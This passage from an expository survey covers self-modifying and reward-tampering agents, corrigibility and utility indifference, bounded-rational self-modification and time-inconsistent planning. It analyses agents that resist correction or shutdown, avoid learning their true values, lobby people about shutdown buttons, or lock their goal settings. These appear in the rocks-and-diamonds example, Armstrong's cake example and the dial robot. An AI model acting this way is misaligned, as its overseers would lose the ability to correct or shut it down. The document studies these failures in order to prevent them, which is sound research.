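*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and two other researchers, analyses the same agents using causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram shows the agent's decisions, the events that may follow, and the agent's rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. A diagram can therefore prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

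In the realistic robot's diagram, a path leads from today's action to tomorrow's dial setting, then to tomorrow's action, the drink the robot makes, and the value of that drink as judged by today's setting. The robot therefore has a possible reason to control the dial. The ignorant robot plans as if tomorrow's dial setting had no effect on tomorrow's action. Its diagram has no arrow from the setting to the action, so it has no reason to protect the dial or to turn it.

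The paper also replaces modification independence with three more precise assumptions. The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, it gives no information about how the world will develop, and the rewards it assigns do not depend on what later reward functions will be. If all three hold, the only aim a realistic agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. Each of Omohundro's exceptions breaks one of these assumptions. An opponent who can see an agent's taste for revenge reacts to the function itself, and a function that takes up scarce memory affects the world through its size. The agent that wants its stored function to equal zero has a utility that depends on its later utility functions.

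The analysis using diagrams is more favourable to ignorant agents than the 2016 paper was. In the game of rocks and diamonds, the agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks at first. A user on the board corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement learner changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. A realistic agent avoids the user and collects rocks. An ignorant agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the special squares, so the user corrects its reward function and it collects diamonds, as its designers intended.

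According to the paper, the choice between a realistic and an ignorant agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Designers may already be making this choice without noticing. Earlier analyses suggest that some versions of SARSA, a learning algorithm that values actions by how the agent actually behaves afterwards, are naturally realistic. Q-learning, which assumes that the best actions will follow, may be naturally ignorant.

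### Resistance to correction

The realistic agent that collects rocks illustrates the main objection to goal preservation. The theorem guarantees that the agent will keep serving u₁, which is good only if u₁ is right. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent will resist if its designers want to fix a mistake in u₁. If the designers meant u₁ to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent will prefer to become one that doesn't learn. It may even stop exploring its surroundings if its designers made it explore more than u₁ justifies.

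*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that avoids learning. The agent thinks it equally likely that its purpose is to bake cakes or to cause deaths, so its current values count each cake and each death as worth 0.5. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake, worth 0.5, or causing three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, so the agent doesn't ask.

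The error is to judge the later act by the agent's present, undecided values. If the agent instead judges each answer by the values that are correct given that answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks. But this is not enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that it will hear "cake", but remains undecided until it hears it. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong therefore adds a condition called "conservation of expected ethics", which says that no action may change the probability the agent expects to give to any set of values, even conditional on some further fact. Under this condition, an agent that can predict the answer must already have adopted it. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

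These agents learn about values much as the traveller learned about the trains. Their fundamental aim is always to do whatever is correct, but their beliefs about what is correct change. In the game of rocks and diamonds, an agent that treats the user's correction as information about its true goal goes straight to the user. But the agent interprets the evidence using assumptions its designers gave it, and it may dismiss a correction it judges uninformative. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that such an agent may ignore a command to shut down if it thinks the human is likely to choose badly.

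Human values also change, and *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes the dilemma this creates for an agent meant to follow them. An agent that always uses people's latest values has a reason to make people easier to please. If it instead judges all its future actions by people's values at one moment, it has a reason to remove the part of its program that updates those values. Hibbard's solution is to use the latest values but give a score of 0 to any action that raises the agent's score by changing them. This depends on the agent learning to recognise such actions in advance, and Hibbard doubts that anyone could prove it would learn to do so.

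### Utility indifference

Another approach leaves the agent's goal alone and removes its reason to prevent changes to that goal. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in 2015 for an agent that accepts correction. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), they require such an agent to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, not to prevent or cause the button press, to ensure that any agents it creates are also corrigible, and otherwise to pursue its goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown because an agent might be right to encourage one if its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

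Armstrong's method, utility indifference, began as a way to make an AI accept an off button. It changes the AI's values rather than making it believe that nobody would ever press the button, because giving a powerful system false beliefs could have unpredictable effects. The shutdown signal passes through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and the AI is made to value a world equally whether the signal gets through or is blocked. The AI therefore gains nothing by interfering with the button.

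The method extends to changes of utility function. Suppose an agent that maximises u receives a signal to maximise v. Its utility after the switch becomes:

U = v − E[v, if the switch happens] + E[u, if the switch is blocked]

When the agent switches from maximising u to maximising v, it loses the amount of v it expects to get and gains the amount of u it would have expected without the switch. Both amounts are constant after the switch, so the agent then simply maximises v. Before the switch, v and its expected value cancel out, so the agent acts as if it would always maximise u.

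Suppose the robot's owner plans to turn the dial from T to C at the end of the first day, and the robot can prevent this by spending that day locking the dial. A realistic robot locks it, because locking leads to four days of tea, worth 4, and not locking leads to only one, worth 1. An indifferent robot gets 1 from making tea on the first day. For the days after the owner turns the dial, it takes the 8 it expects from coffee, subtracts 8, and adds the 4 it would have got from tea. The total is 5, more than the 4 from locking the dial, so it makes tea on the first day, lets the owner turn the dial, and then makes coffee as the owner wants.

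The indifferent robot plans much as an ignorant one does, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports a proof by Armstrong that ignorance and indifference are in a certain sense equivalent. Unlike the ignorant robot, the indifferent one knows that it will soon be making coffee. Its indifference also covers only the changes its designers have approved. If they approve only changes made by the owner, the robot will still avoid a recipe that would knock the dial.

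### What indifference costs

Because v cancels out before the switch, the agent doesn't care what happens to the things it will value later. Suppose that on the first day someone offers the indifferent robot a slightly better cup of tea, worth 1.1, if it throws away all the coffee in the house. The robot expects 1.1 + 0 − 0 + 4 = 5.1 if it accepts and 5 if it refuses, so it accepts. When the owner then turns the dial, the robot wants to make coffee but has none. Armstrong says that this willingness to sacrifice future values for a tiny gain now may be undesirable, but that indifference requires it.

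An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the means of correcting it working. It won't disable a shutdown button to avoid being shut down, but it may take the button apart for materials or build other agents without one. Armstrong suggests combining indifference with measures that actively protect the button. Designers could also give the agent some incentive to learn new values. It would then favour changing its values instead of being indifferent, but by an amount the designers could calculate.

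The size of the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a crude version in which the agent, on shutdown, receives the value it expected when it reached the button. The agent may still do better by taking a route that avoids the button, or by turning itself into an agent without a button. The paper suggests giving the agent the value it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether.

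Later work has repaired some of these faults. *Human Control* (2023) describes "causal indifference", in which the agent evaluates its plans as if something outside its influence determined the instruction. Such an agent has a reason to prepare for every possible instruction and to avoid building agents that would ignore one, but it still has no reason to keep the human properly informed. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds a correction term to the utility function and tests it in a small simulated world where the agent can lobby people to press the button sooner or later. The agent stopped lobbying with the correction, but it needed further safeguards as the world became more complex.

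Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, change the event on which the agent's reward depends. In their example, a robot at a concert is meant to give wristbands to adults and later sell drinks to people who wear them. To sell more drinks, it gives everyone a wristband. Suppose its reward for a drink instead depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults, because nothing it does can change the answer to that hypothetical question. But people's actual actions can't change the answer either, so this version doesn't let them control the robot through what they do, which was the purpose of the button.

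*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a reason why none of these repairs is complete. It proves that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises its discounted total reward meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every world of a certain class. These worlds contain an off switch and an action that permanently replaces all rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward. An agent that maximises the rewards it will actually receive has a reason to take that action, as a hedonistic agent would. A realistic agent has no such reason, because it judges the new rewards by its old reward function, but this also gives it a reason to stop anyone from correcting that function.

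## What happens when self-modifying agents reason imperfectly?

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent keeps serving its first utility function no matter how often it rewrites itself, as long as it always finds the best option, which no physical agent can do. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) used the same model to work out how much an agent with a small flaw can lose. For one kind of flaw, the loss can grow exponentially until the agent achieves nothing.

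### Four kinds of bounded agent

Each of the four agents has a single flaw.

- An ε-optimizer has the right utility function and the right beliefs, but it may choose an action whose value is up to ε below the best available.
- An ε-misaligned agent always finds the best action by its own utility function, but that function may be wrong by up to ε at each step.
- An ε-ignorant agent has a faulty belief ρ. The probability it gives to any set of next percepts may be wrong by up to ε.
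- An impatient agent uses a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, γ*, so it gives the future too little weight.

The loss at step t is the difference between the most the agent could achieve from then on and what it will achieve. The table gives the worst case for each agent. In the examples γ is 0.9, so no history can be worth more than 10, and ε is 0.01. The impatient agent's loss uses the correct discount factor, here 0.99, so a history can be worth up to 100.

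| Agent | Worst-case loss from step t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimizer | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 1.03 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
| ε-misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| ε-ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Impatient | About (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γᵏ = 1/2 | About 87 out of 100 |

Only the ε-optimizer's loss depends on t. The other three agents optimise perfectly, but with slightly wrong inputs. They reject any successor that looks worse according to those inputs, so the flaw stays the same size.

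The impatient agent's loss is large from the start. Suppose it can have either seven perfect days and then nothing, or seven wasted days and then perfect days forever. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first plan is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent chooses the first. With the correct factor of 0.99, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2. But an impatient agent that could not modify itself would make the same mistake.

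### How a small error grows

Suppose the dial robot works forever instead of for five days, with γ = 1/2, and we score every day by setting T. Tea every day is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Let ε be 0.25. Each day, the current policy determines which drink the robot makes and which policy it uses the next day.

| Day | Policy | What it does | Value from that day on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Makes tea, picks B | 1.75 | 0.25 |
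| 2 | B | Makes tea, picks C | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | C | Makes tea, picks D | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | D | Makes coffee for ever | 0 | 2 |

Policy A is within the permitted error. On day one, the coffee is three days away, so the loss from it is discounted to an eighth of 2, or 0.25. But the permitted error applies only to A's choice. B is slightly worse than A and picks C, which is worse again. The loss doubles each day because the coffee is a day closer and so is discounted less. Tětek and colleagues use a similar chain of policies to show that their bound is nearly exact.

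The bounded loss is also an average over what might happen. The robot could adopt a successor that works perfectly unless it receives one rare percept, after which it never makes tea again. If that percept has a probability of 1/8, the expected loss is still at most 0.25.

The loss in value discounted from day one never exceeds ε, so someone who cares only about that value has no reason to worry. However, designers may discount future value only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and may care about day four as much as day one. For them, a small ε doesn't guarantee that the agent will perform well in the distant future. The result describes a worst case, so it doesn't show how often such agents would deteriorate in practice.

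The result also depends on the agent used for comparison. A single unchanging policy of "make tea for three days, then coffee for ever" would lose exactly as much as the chain. Tětek and colleagues assume that an agent without self-modification stays within ε of the best choice in every situation, as it would if it decided afresh each day with the same small error. On this reading, self-modification is dangerous because it can remove the decision procedure that kept the error small. Telling the agent about its ε may not help, because its reasoning about ε would be subject to the same error.

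### An environment that changes the learner

In that model, the agent changes only when it chooses to. *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) lets the environment change the agent too. Each agent consists of sensors, available actions and a "brain", which takes in the latest reward and percepts and returns an action and the brain for the next step. The rule that updates the world takes in the world's state and the agents and returns new versions of both, so it can add a camera to an agent, remove a limb or rewrite the agent's learning rule.

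Miles tested this on Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest expected reward and sometimes picks one at random to explore. Everitt and colleagues don't count Q-learning's ordinary updates as self-modification, but Miles's environments change the learning rule itself.

In the first environment, an agent on a ten-by-ten grid earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches a goal. One square contains "whisky", which permanently makes 90% of the agent's moves exploratory. The Q-learner had no way to avoid the whisky and earned little after drinking it. When Miles added "java", which lowers the share of exploratory moves to 5%, the Q-learner learned to drink it and then avoid the whisky. It failed again with "soap", which erases its table of learned values, including anything it has learned about soap.

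Miles's own algorithm, "just-copy-it", tests each change on a copy. When the agent finds an untested modification, it creates a copy that takes it, then waits 1,000 steps while recording the copy's reward. It then deletes the copy, and takes the modification itself only if the copy earned more than the agent had been earning. This agent learned to avoid soap and usually avoided whisky, though in one run it drank the whisky because the copy had been lucky. It accepted longer legs, which let it move two squares at a time, but kept refusing a camera with a wider view, because the camera made the table too large for the copy to fill in during the trial.

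In the second environment, the agent sorts files on a computer that also contains three programs. One gives the agent a faster sorting method, one removes all its sorting methods, and one erases its table. A Q-learner that could run programs ran the one that removed its sorting methods and then earned nothing. A Q-learner that could not run programs did reasonably well with the slow method. The just-copy-it agent gained the faster sorting method and avoided the two harmful programs.

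These conditions made copying easy. The environment supplied an action for making copies and a sensor that detected modifications, and the soap could not reach the original agent's memory through the copy. A modification that did no harm for a million steps would pass the trial. The copy also avoided all further modifications, so the trial could not expose a policy like B, which makes good tea but picks a bad successor. Almost everything else about these agents can change, but their rewards come from a fixed function outside them.

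### Losing the ability to learn

A self-modifying agent can accept a change because the change raises utility on the evidence so far, even though it destroys the conditions the agent needs to learn from later evidence. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility-learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

In their example, an agent learns to sort points on a line into two classes, using the sign of a polynomial. It raises the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases its utility. Raising the degree never worsens the best possible fit to the data, since the lower-degree polynomials remain available. But with ten examples, a polynomial of degree nine can match any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the polynomial will classify an eleventh point correctly.

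The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues proved that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the set of all rules its self-modifications could ever lead it to use has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that some fixed number of examples is enough to come close to the best available rule with high probability, whatever the source of the data.

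The limit has to apply to the whole collection, because an agent that could move through an endless series of one-rule families might be able to fit anything, even though each family has a VC dimension of 0.

To stay within the limit, the agent can use what Wang and colleagues call a Two-Gate rule. It accepts a change only if both conditions hold:

- The error on separate validation data falls by a margin τ, plus an allowance for chance.
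- The new rules belong to a larger family that someone fixed in advance, with a VC dimension below a cap suited to the amount of data.

With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. For example, if τ is 0.02, an agent whose error starts at 0.30 and cannot fall below 0.10 can make at most ten changes.

The theorem is about a guarantee that holds for every source of data. An agent can lose this guarantee and still learn well, as large neural networks often do in practice. The agent in the theorem is also short-sighted, because it accepts any change that it can prove will raise its utility immediately. A realistic agent that foresaw the damage to its learning would count that damage against the change, if it could estimate it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can edit the gates in the Two-Gate rule may have a reason to loosen them, and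 they do not claim to solve this problem.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a safe agent must remain "teachable", meaning that corrections still change its behaviour in general. They trained two small classifiers, neither of which modified itself, on synthetic data, stopping the first at a fixed training budget and continuing the second past it. Accuracy hardly differed, at 0.917 and 0.915, but the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. The same set of corrections then improved the first by 0.0050 and the second by 0.0044. Both gains had a spread of more than 0.003, so this is weak evidence that the second was harder to correct.

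### Restoring a self-description

Some agents built on language models can edit their memory of past exchanges and a text file that describes their character. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether reversing an edit to the description also reverses the change in behaviour.

The original description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, while the edited one called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. Under the edited description, the agent had repeated exchanges in which users rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose which ones to store. Tallam then restored the original description but left the stored exchanges in memory. A second language model scored the agent's answers to five tasks, such as how to handle a suspicious payment.

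| Description and memory | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the decisive style by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after the original description was restored.

A second experiment used two smaller models from different companies, ten tasks and 240 answers, and measured the distance between texts instead of relying on a judge. With the original description restored, the answers were still far from the original ones. For one model, the distance in meaning was on average 78% of what it had been under the edited description with memory, and for the other it was 80%. The corresponding figures for the number of changed characters were 92% and 95%.

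This evidence is weaker than it looks. The memory consisted of fifty technical questions and answers that Tallam supplied, so the "restored" agent just had the original description and fifty unrelated items to read. As Tallam acknowledges, the experiment cannot separate an effect of memory from the effect of any change in what the model reads, because no condition restored the description and also cleared the memory.

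The first experiment is better evidence that behaviour can outlast a description, though it tested only one model on five tasks. It does not show that a preference survived, because the memory contained evidence that users like quick, confident answers. An agent that had always wanted to please its users would act on that evidence under either description, just as the traveller takes the bus when she hears that the train line has closed.

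### Letting agents revise their values

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave a coding agent a short statement of values and had it improve a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. The agent ran on the language model Claude Opus 5. Four statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The openness statement, for example, told the agent to prefer bold transformations to safe, incremental ones. One control group had no values statement, and another had irrelevant text of similar length. Each version ran ten times on each of six tasks.

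When the value statements stayed fixed, agents given openness statements did better across the six tasks than agents given no values, and agents given conservation statements did worse. The statements also affected what the agents built. One task, from a set of programming-contest problems called ALE-Bench, required a program that drew a polygon meeting some constraints. All ten openness agents wrote programs that searched freely over the cells of a grid or used graph cuts, while all ten conservation agents kept to a simpler search by columns.

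Liang and colleagues then let the agents revise their own values in every session of this task. The average score for openness fell from 571,927 to 557,242, while that for conservation rose from 511,544 to 536,851. The other four averages did not detectably change. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages shrank by about two thirds, from 60,383 to 20,391.

Agents' scores can converge even if their values do not. According to a preliminary reading by Liang and colleagues, most of the revised statements became highly specific to the task, and the statements tended to grow to several times their original length. Agents with different values could write programs that score alike just because they all added notes on what works for polygons. Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee the design of values. The results only partly support this conclusion, because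 revision hurt the best statement but helped the worst, and because the results come from a single task.

### Is a written value statement a preference?

Liang and colleagues describe a value statement as guidance for decisions that the task and its score leave open. If so, the score determines which programs are better, and the statement affects how the agent searches for them. A value statement such as "Try bold changes" may then be only advice about method, which belongs in the agent's beliefs or policy rather than in its preference state θ.

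One could test this by giving the openness agent a choice between a cautious program with a high score and a bold one with a lower score. If it knowingly chose the bold one, the statement would have changed how it ranks outcomes, as θ does. The experiment did not include such a choice.

Some evidence counts against treating the text as a utility function. A utility function depends on outcomes, so rewording a statement without changing its content should not matter. Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement as a set of rules and as a list of outcomes to value, keeping the same commitments. The average score fell from 571,927 for the original to 559,659 for the rules and 561,063 for the outcomes. The new versions were longer, which may explain part of the fall, but a utility function should not depend on length either. In Tallam's first experiment, the same description went with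 very different answers depending on the memory, so the description does not determine behaviour by itself.

It is debatable whether editing such a file is self-modification. In both studies, the language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, stayed fixed, so the same rule produced every answer from the text the model received. In the framework of Everitt and colleagues, a modeller could treat the edited file as part of the history and say that the policy never changed, as with Q-learning. If the modeller counts the file as part of the agent, as Orseau and Ring do with memory, the edit changes the agent's internal state. Whether it also changes θ depends on whether the agent now evaluates outcomes differently. This is easy to check for the dial robot, because a table gives the worth of each drink at each setting. Neither study measured a similar table of how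 the agent values outcomes when given a particular paragraph of text.

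## How should an agent plan when it expects to want something else later?

An agent's preferences can also change without the agent choosing it, and sometimes the agent can foresee the change. Suppose the dial robot knows that its dial, now at T, will move to C at the start of day three unless it spends day one bolting the dial in place. On days one and two, it judges the whole week by setting T, so it wants as much tea as possible. From day three, unless it has bolted the dial, it will judge everything by setting C and want only coffee.

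### Strotz's problem

The economist Robert Strotz, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), asked whether a person will keep to the best plan she can make today if she is free to reconsider it and nothing unexpected happens. In his example, she has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period of time. At date τ, she gives a consumption plan C the value:

U(τ) = Σ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t)

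The sum runs over all dates t (Strotz used an integral because time in his model is continuous). Here u is the utility of consuming C(t) on date t, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away that date is. Strotz gives the example of a glass of champagne on 26 September. The extra value he places on it because that day is his birthday is part of u and stays the same while he waits. If he also cares about it more as the day gets closer, that change is part of λ.

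The best plan at date 0 equalizes discounted marginal utility across dates, so moving a little consumption from one date to another would not improve it. When the person reconsiders later, she weights the remaining dates differently, so a different plan usually meets this condition. Strotz concluded that she will generally abandon her original plan, even though she has learned nothing new.

The philosopher Edward McClennen observes in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* that the technical parts of Strotz's paper mostly concern one special case, in which a person overvalues the near future. The dial robot gives all five days equal weight, but its utility function changes. Strotz warned that planning becomes more complicated when more than the weights can change, but the responses he described apply to the robot too.

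### Four ways to plan

Strotz described three ways to deal with such a conflict, and McClennen later developed a fourth.

- A naive planner finds the best plan by its present preferences and takes the first step. At the next step it does the same again, with whatever preferences it has by then. Each time, it assumes that it will carry out the rest of the plan.
- A sophisticated planner works backwards. It starts with the last decision and predicts what it will choose there, given the preferences it will have by then. It then goes to the decision before, treating the later choice as settled, and continues until it reaches the present. Strotz called this "consistent planning", because it selects the best plan among those the agent will actually follow.
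- A planner that precommits acts now to remove a later option, or to attach a penalty to it.
- A resolute planner chooses the best plan by its present preferences and carries it out even when it would by then prefer something else.

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* compares three kinds of planner using an example from the economist Peter Hammond. A person is thinking of trying an addictive drug. She would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop. Her second choice is never to take it, and her last is to become an addict. But once she has started, she will prefer to go on. A naive planner starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated planner predicts that she would not stop, so she compares addiction with abstinence and never starts. A resolute planner takes the drug and then stops, as she planned.

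The naive robot plans to make tea for five days, which is worth 5 when scored by setting T, and sees no reason to spend a day on the bolt. It makes tea for two days. Then the dial moves and it makes coffee for three days, so it gets only 2 when scored by setting T.

The sophisticated robot works backwards from day five. On days five, four and three, it will make coffee if the dial is at C and tea if the dial is at T. On day two the dial is still at T, so it will make tea. On day one it therefore compares two options. Making tea gives two days of tea and three of coffee, worth 2 under setting T. Bolting the dial uses up day one but gives four days of tea, worth 4, so the robot bolts the dial.

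A resolute robot does not need the bolt. It makes tea on all five days, including the three when its dial is at C.

| Planner | What it does | Value by setting T | Value by the setting in force each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Tea for two days, coffee for three | 2 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | Bolts the dial, tea for four days | 4 | 4 |
| Resolute | Tea for five days | 5 | 2 |

The two measures rank the planners in opposite orders. The robot can use backward induction to work out how to satisfy its day-one preferences, but not to decide whether its later preferences should also count.

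Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent is a sophisticated planner because it judges the future by its present utility function but predicts its later actions from the policy it will have then. Such an agent treats precommitment as another action to consider. Without the bolt, the sophisticated robot would act as the naive one does, but it would expect 2 from the start.

Precommitment usually means giving something up. Strotz took his university salary in twelve instalments a year instead of nine, although this lost him interest he could have used. He thought people would precommit more often if they were more certain of their future wants and opportunities. If the robot's dial has only a probability p of moving, leaving it alone is worth 5 − 3p as measured by setting T, so bolting it is better only if p is more than a third.

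### Which ways of discounting keep plans consistent?

Strotz proved that, when weights depend only on delay, a person will always keep to her earlier plans only if λ(t) = kᵗ. This is the geometric discounting of the standard model, with k in place of γ. In 1956, such a person gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance as she will in 1957, so she would divide her consumption between them the same way in either year.

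Economists often use hyperbolic discounting instead, because some experiments suggest it describes people better. It gives a reward n days away the weight 1/(1 + κn), where a larger κ means less patience. If κ is 0.2, a person choosing between $100 on one day and $110 the next values them as follows.

| When the person decides | $100 | $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the $100 is due | 100/7 = 14.3 | 110/7.2 = 15.3 |
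| On the day the $100 is due | 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.7 |

Suppose someone plans to wait for $110 rather than take $100 sooner, but takes the $100 when the day comes. A geometric discounter would never reverse her choice this way, because she would compare 100 with 110 × k both when planning and when choosing, where k is her discount factor for the extra wait. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) report in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people do reverse this choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who always means to save for retirement but, as each payment comes due, prefers to spend it on another small indulgence.

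Lattimore and Hutter extended Strotz's result to agents whose way of discounting changes with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. They proved that its plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that:

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

The agent may scale all its weights up or down as it ages, but it may not change their proportions. If the proportion between the weights for two dates changed, someone could offer the agent a choice between a reward at one date and a reward at the other, sized so that it would plan to take one and later prefer the other.

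Geometric discounting meets this condition, as does any set of weights that depends only on the calendar date. An agent could give every reward before some final step a weight of 1 and every later reward a weight of 0, or it could give step t the weight 1/t². With the 1/t² weights, the agent at step 10 gives step 20 a quarter of the present's weight, and at step 100 it gives a quarter to step 200, so it looks further ahead as it gets older. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes this combination of consistency and a growing horizon as an effective way to discount. Work on universal artificial intelligence still relies on such weights. For instance, Kim and Lee extend their results about AIQI only to time-consistent discounting.

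An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead breaks the condition and can do very badly as a result. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at step one, 2/3 at step two, 3/4 at step three and so on. It counts only rewards at the present step and the next. At step one it plans to wait and collect 2/3, but at step two it can see the 3/4, so it waits again. It waits forever and gets nothing. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 would collect 3/4 at step three. Lattimore and Hutter note that many game-playing programs use a moving horizon of this kind but seldom seem to suffer badly, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

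Small inconsistencies in how an agent discounts future rewards do only limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter proved that the agent's loss, measured by its first set of discount weights, is at most about the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different times. Rounding errors in a geometric discount factor will therefore not make an agent wait forever.

None of these results helps the dial robot. Its weights are always equal, so they meet the condition, but it still abandons its plan because u changes. Choosing the right discount function prevents only the conflicts that come from discounting.

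### Later selves as players in a game

Strotz wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", but his method for the sophisticated planner did not build on this idea. He replaced the planner's true discount function λ with the geometric function that falls at the same rate at the present moment. *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2007) reports that Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that this analysis was defective. Economists then began to model the agent as a series of players, one for each decision, each with their own preferences about the whole outcome.

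In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the player at step one weights the three rewards 2, 1 and 2. The player at step two weights the last two rewards 3 and 1.

| Route | Rewards | Value to player one | Value to player two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at step one | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Go on, then stop at step two | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on twice | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

Player one would most like to go on twice. But player two would stop, which would leave player one with 5, so player one stops at once and gets 8.

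Now suppose stopping at step two brings a reward of 1 instead of 3. The value of stopping there falls from 9 to 3 for player two, so player two goes on. Player one can then count on getting 9, so it goes on too. Making a later option worse has made the whole route more attractive. An agent with a single fixed set of weights would never respond like this, because lowering a reward can only make the routes that include it worse. Lattimore and Hutter use this pair of cases to prove that no fixed set of weights reproduces everything a sophisticated planner does.

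They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a policy that no player has a reason to leave at its own step, given what the others will do. They prove that at least one exists if the agent has finitely many actions and percepts and the value of very late rewards shrinks towards zero.

The agent that waits forever, however, has exactly two such policies. In one, it would collect the reward at any odd-numbered step, and in the other at any even-numbered step. Player one does better to wait for the 2/3 if player two will collect, and to take the 1/2 at once if player two will wait. Both policies are stable, but they give different rewards. Player one might simply choose the policy it prefers, but Lattimore and Hutter say that how the players would choose in general is surprisingly understudied. They count this as a further reason to use consistent discounting.

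### When there is no best consistent plan

Sophisticated planning can also fail to give any answer. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari discovered this in 1973, and *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) gives a numerical version. A person consumes over four periods, and in each period she gives all later consumption half the weight of present consumption.

- In period one she chooses an amount x between 0.4 and 0.8, and consumes 1 − x.
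- In period two she either saves, consuming 0.4 now and 1 in each of the last two periods, or splurges, consuming 1 now.
- If she splurged, then in period three she either consumes x and has nothing in period four, or consumes nothing and has 1 in period four.

Working backwards, in period three she compares x with half of 1. She takes x if it is more than 0.5, and otherwise waits. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the rule is that she does what she would have wanted in period two, which is to wait.)

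In period two, saving is worth 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. If x is 0.5 or less, she knows she will wait in period three, so splurging is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and she splurges. If x is between 0.5 and 0.8, splurging is worth 1 + x/2, which is less than 1.4, so she saves.

In period one, the whole plan is worth 2.2 − x if she will save and 2 − x if she will splurge. If she chooses x = 0.4, she will splurge, and the plan is worth 1.6. If she chooses 0.51, she will save, and it is worth 1.69. At 0.501 it is worth 1.699. She wants the smallest x above 0.5, but there is no such number, and at 0.5 itself she will splurge and the value drops to 1.5, so whatever she chooses, another choice would have been better.

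A different rule for ties would fix this example, but Gul and Pesendorfer say that any rule based only on past consumption causes similar problems in other cases. They proved that the difficulty is general when consumption can vary continuously, there are more than three periods, and the person's preferences reverse even over small stakes. Peleg and Yaari's own remedy lets later behaviour depend on which options the person had earlier, as well as on what she consumed. This guarantees a solution, but a tiny change in the options can then cause a jump in behaviour, which defeats much of the purpose of a continuous model.

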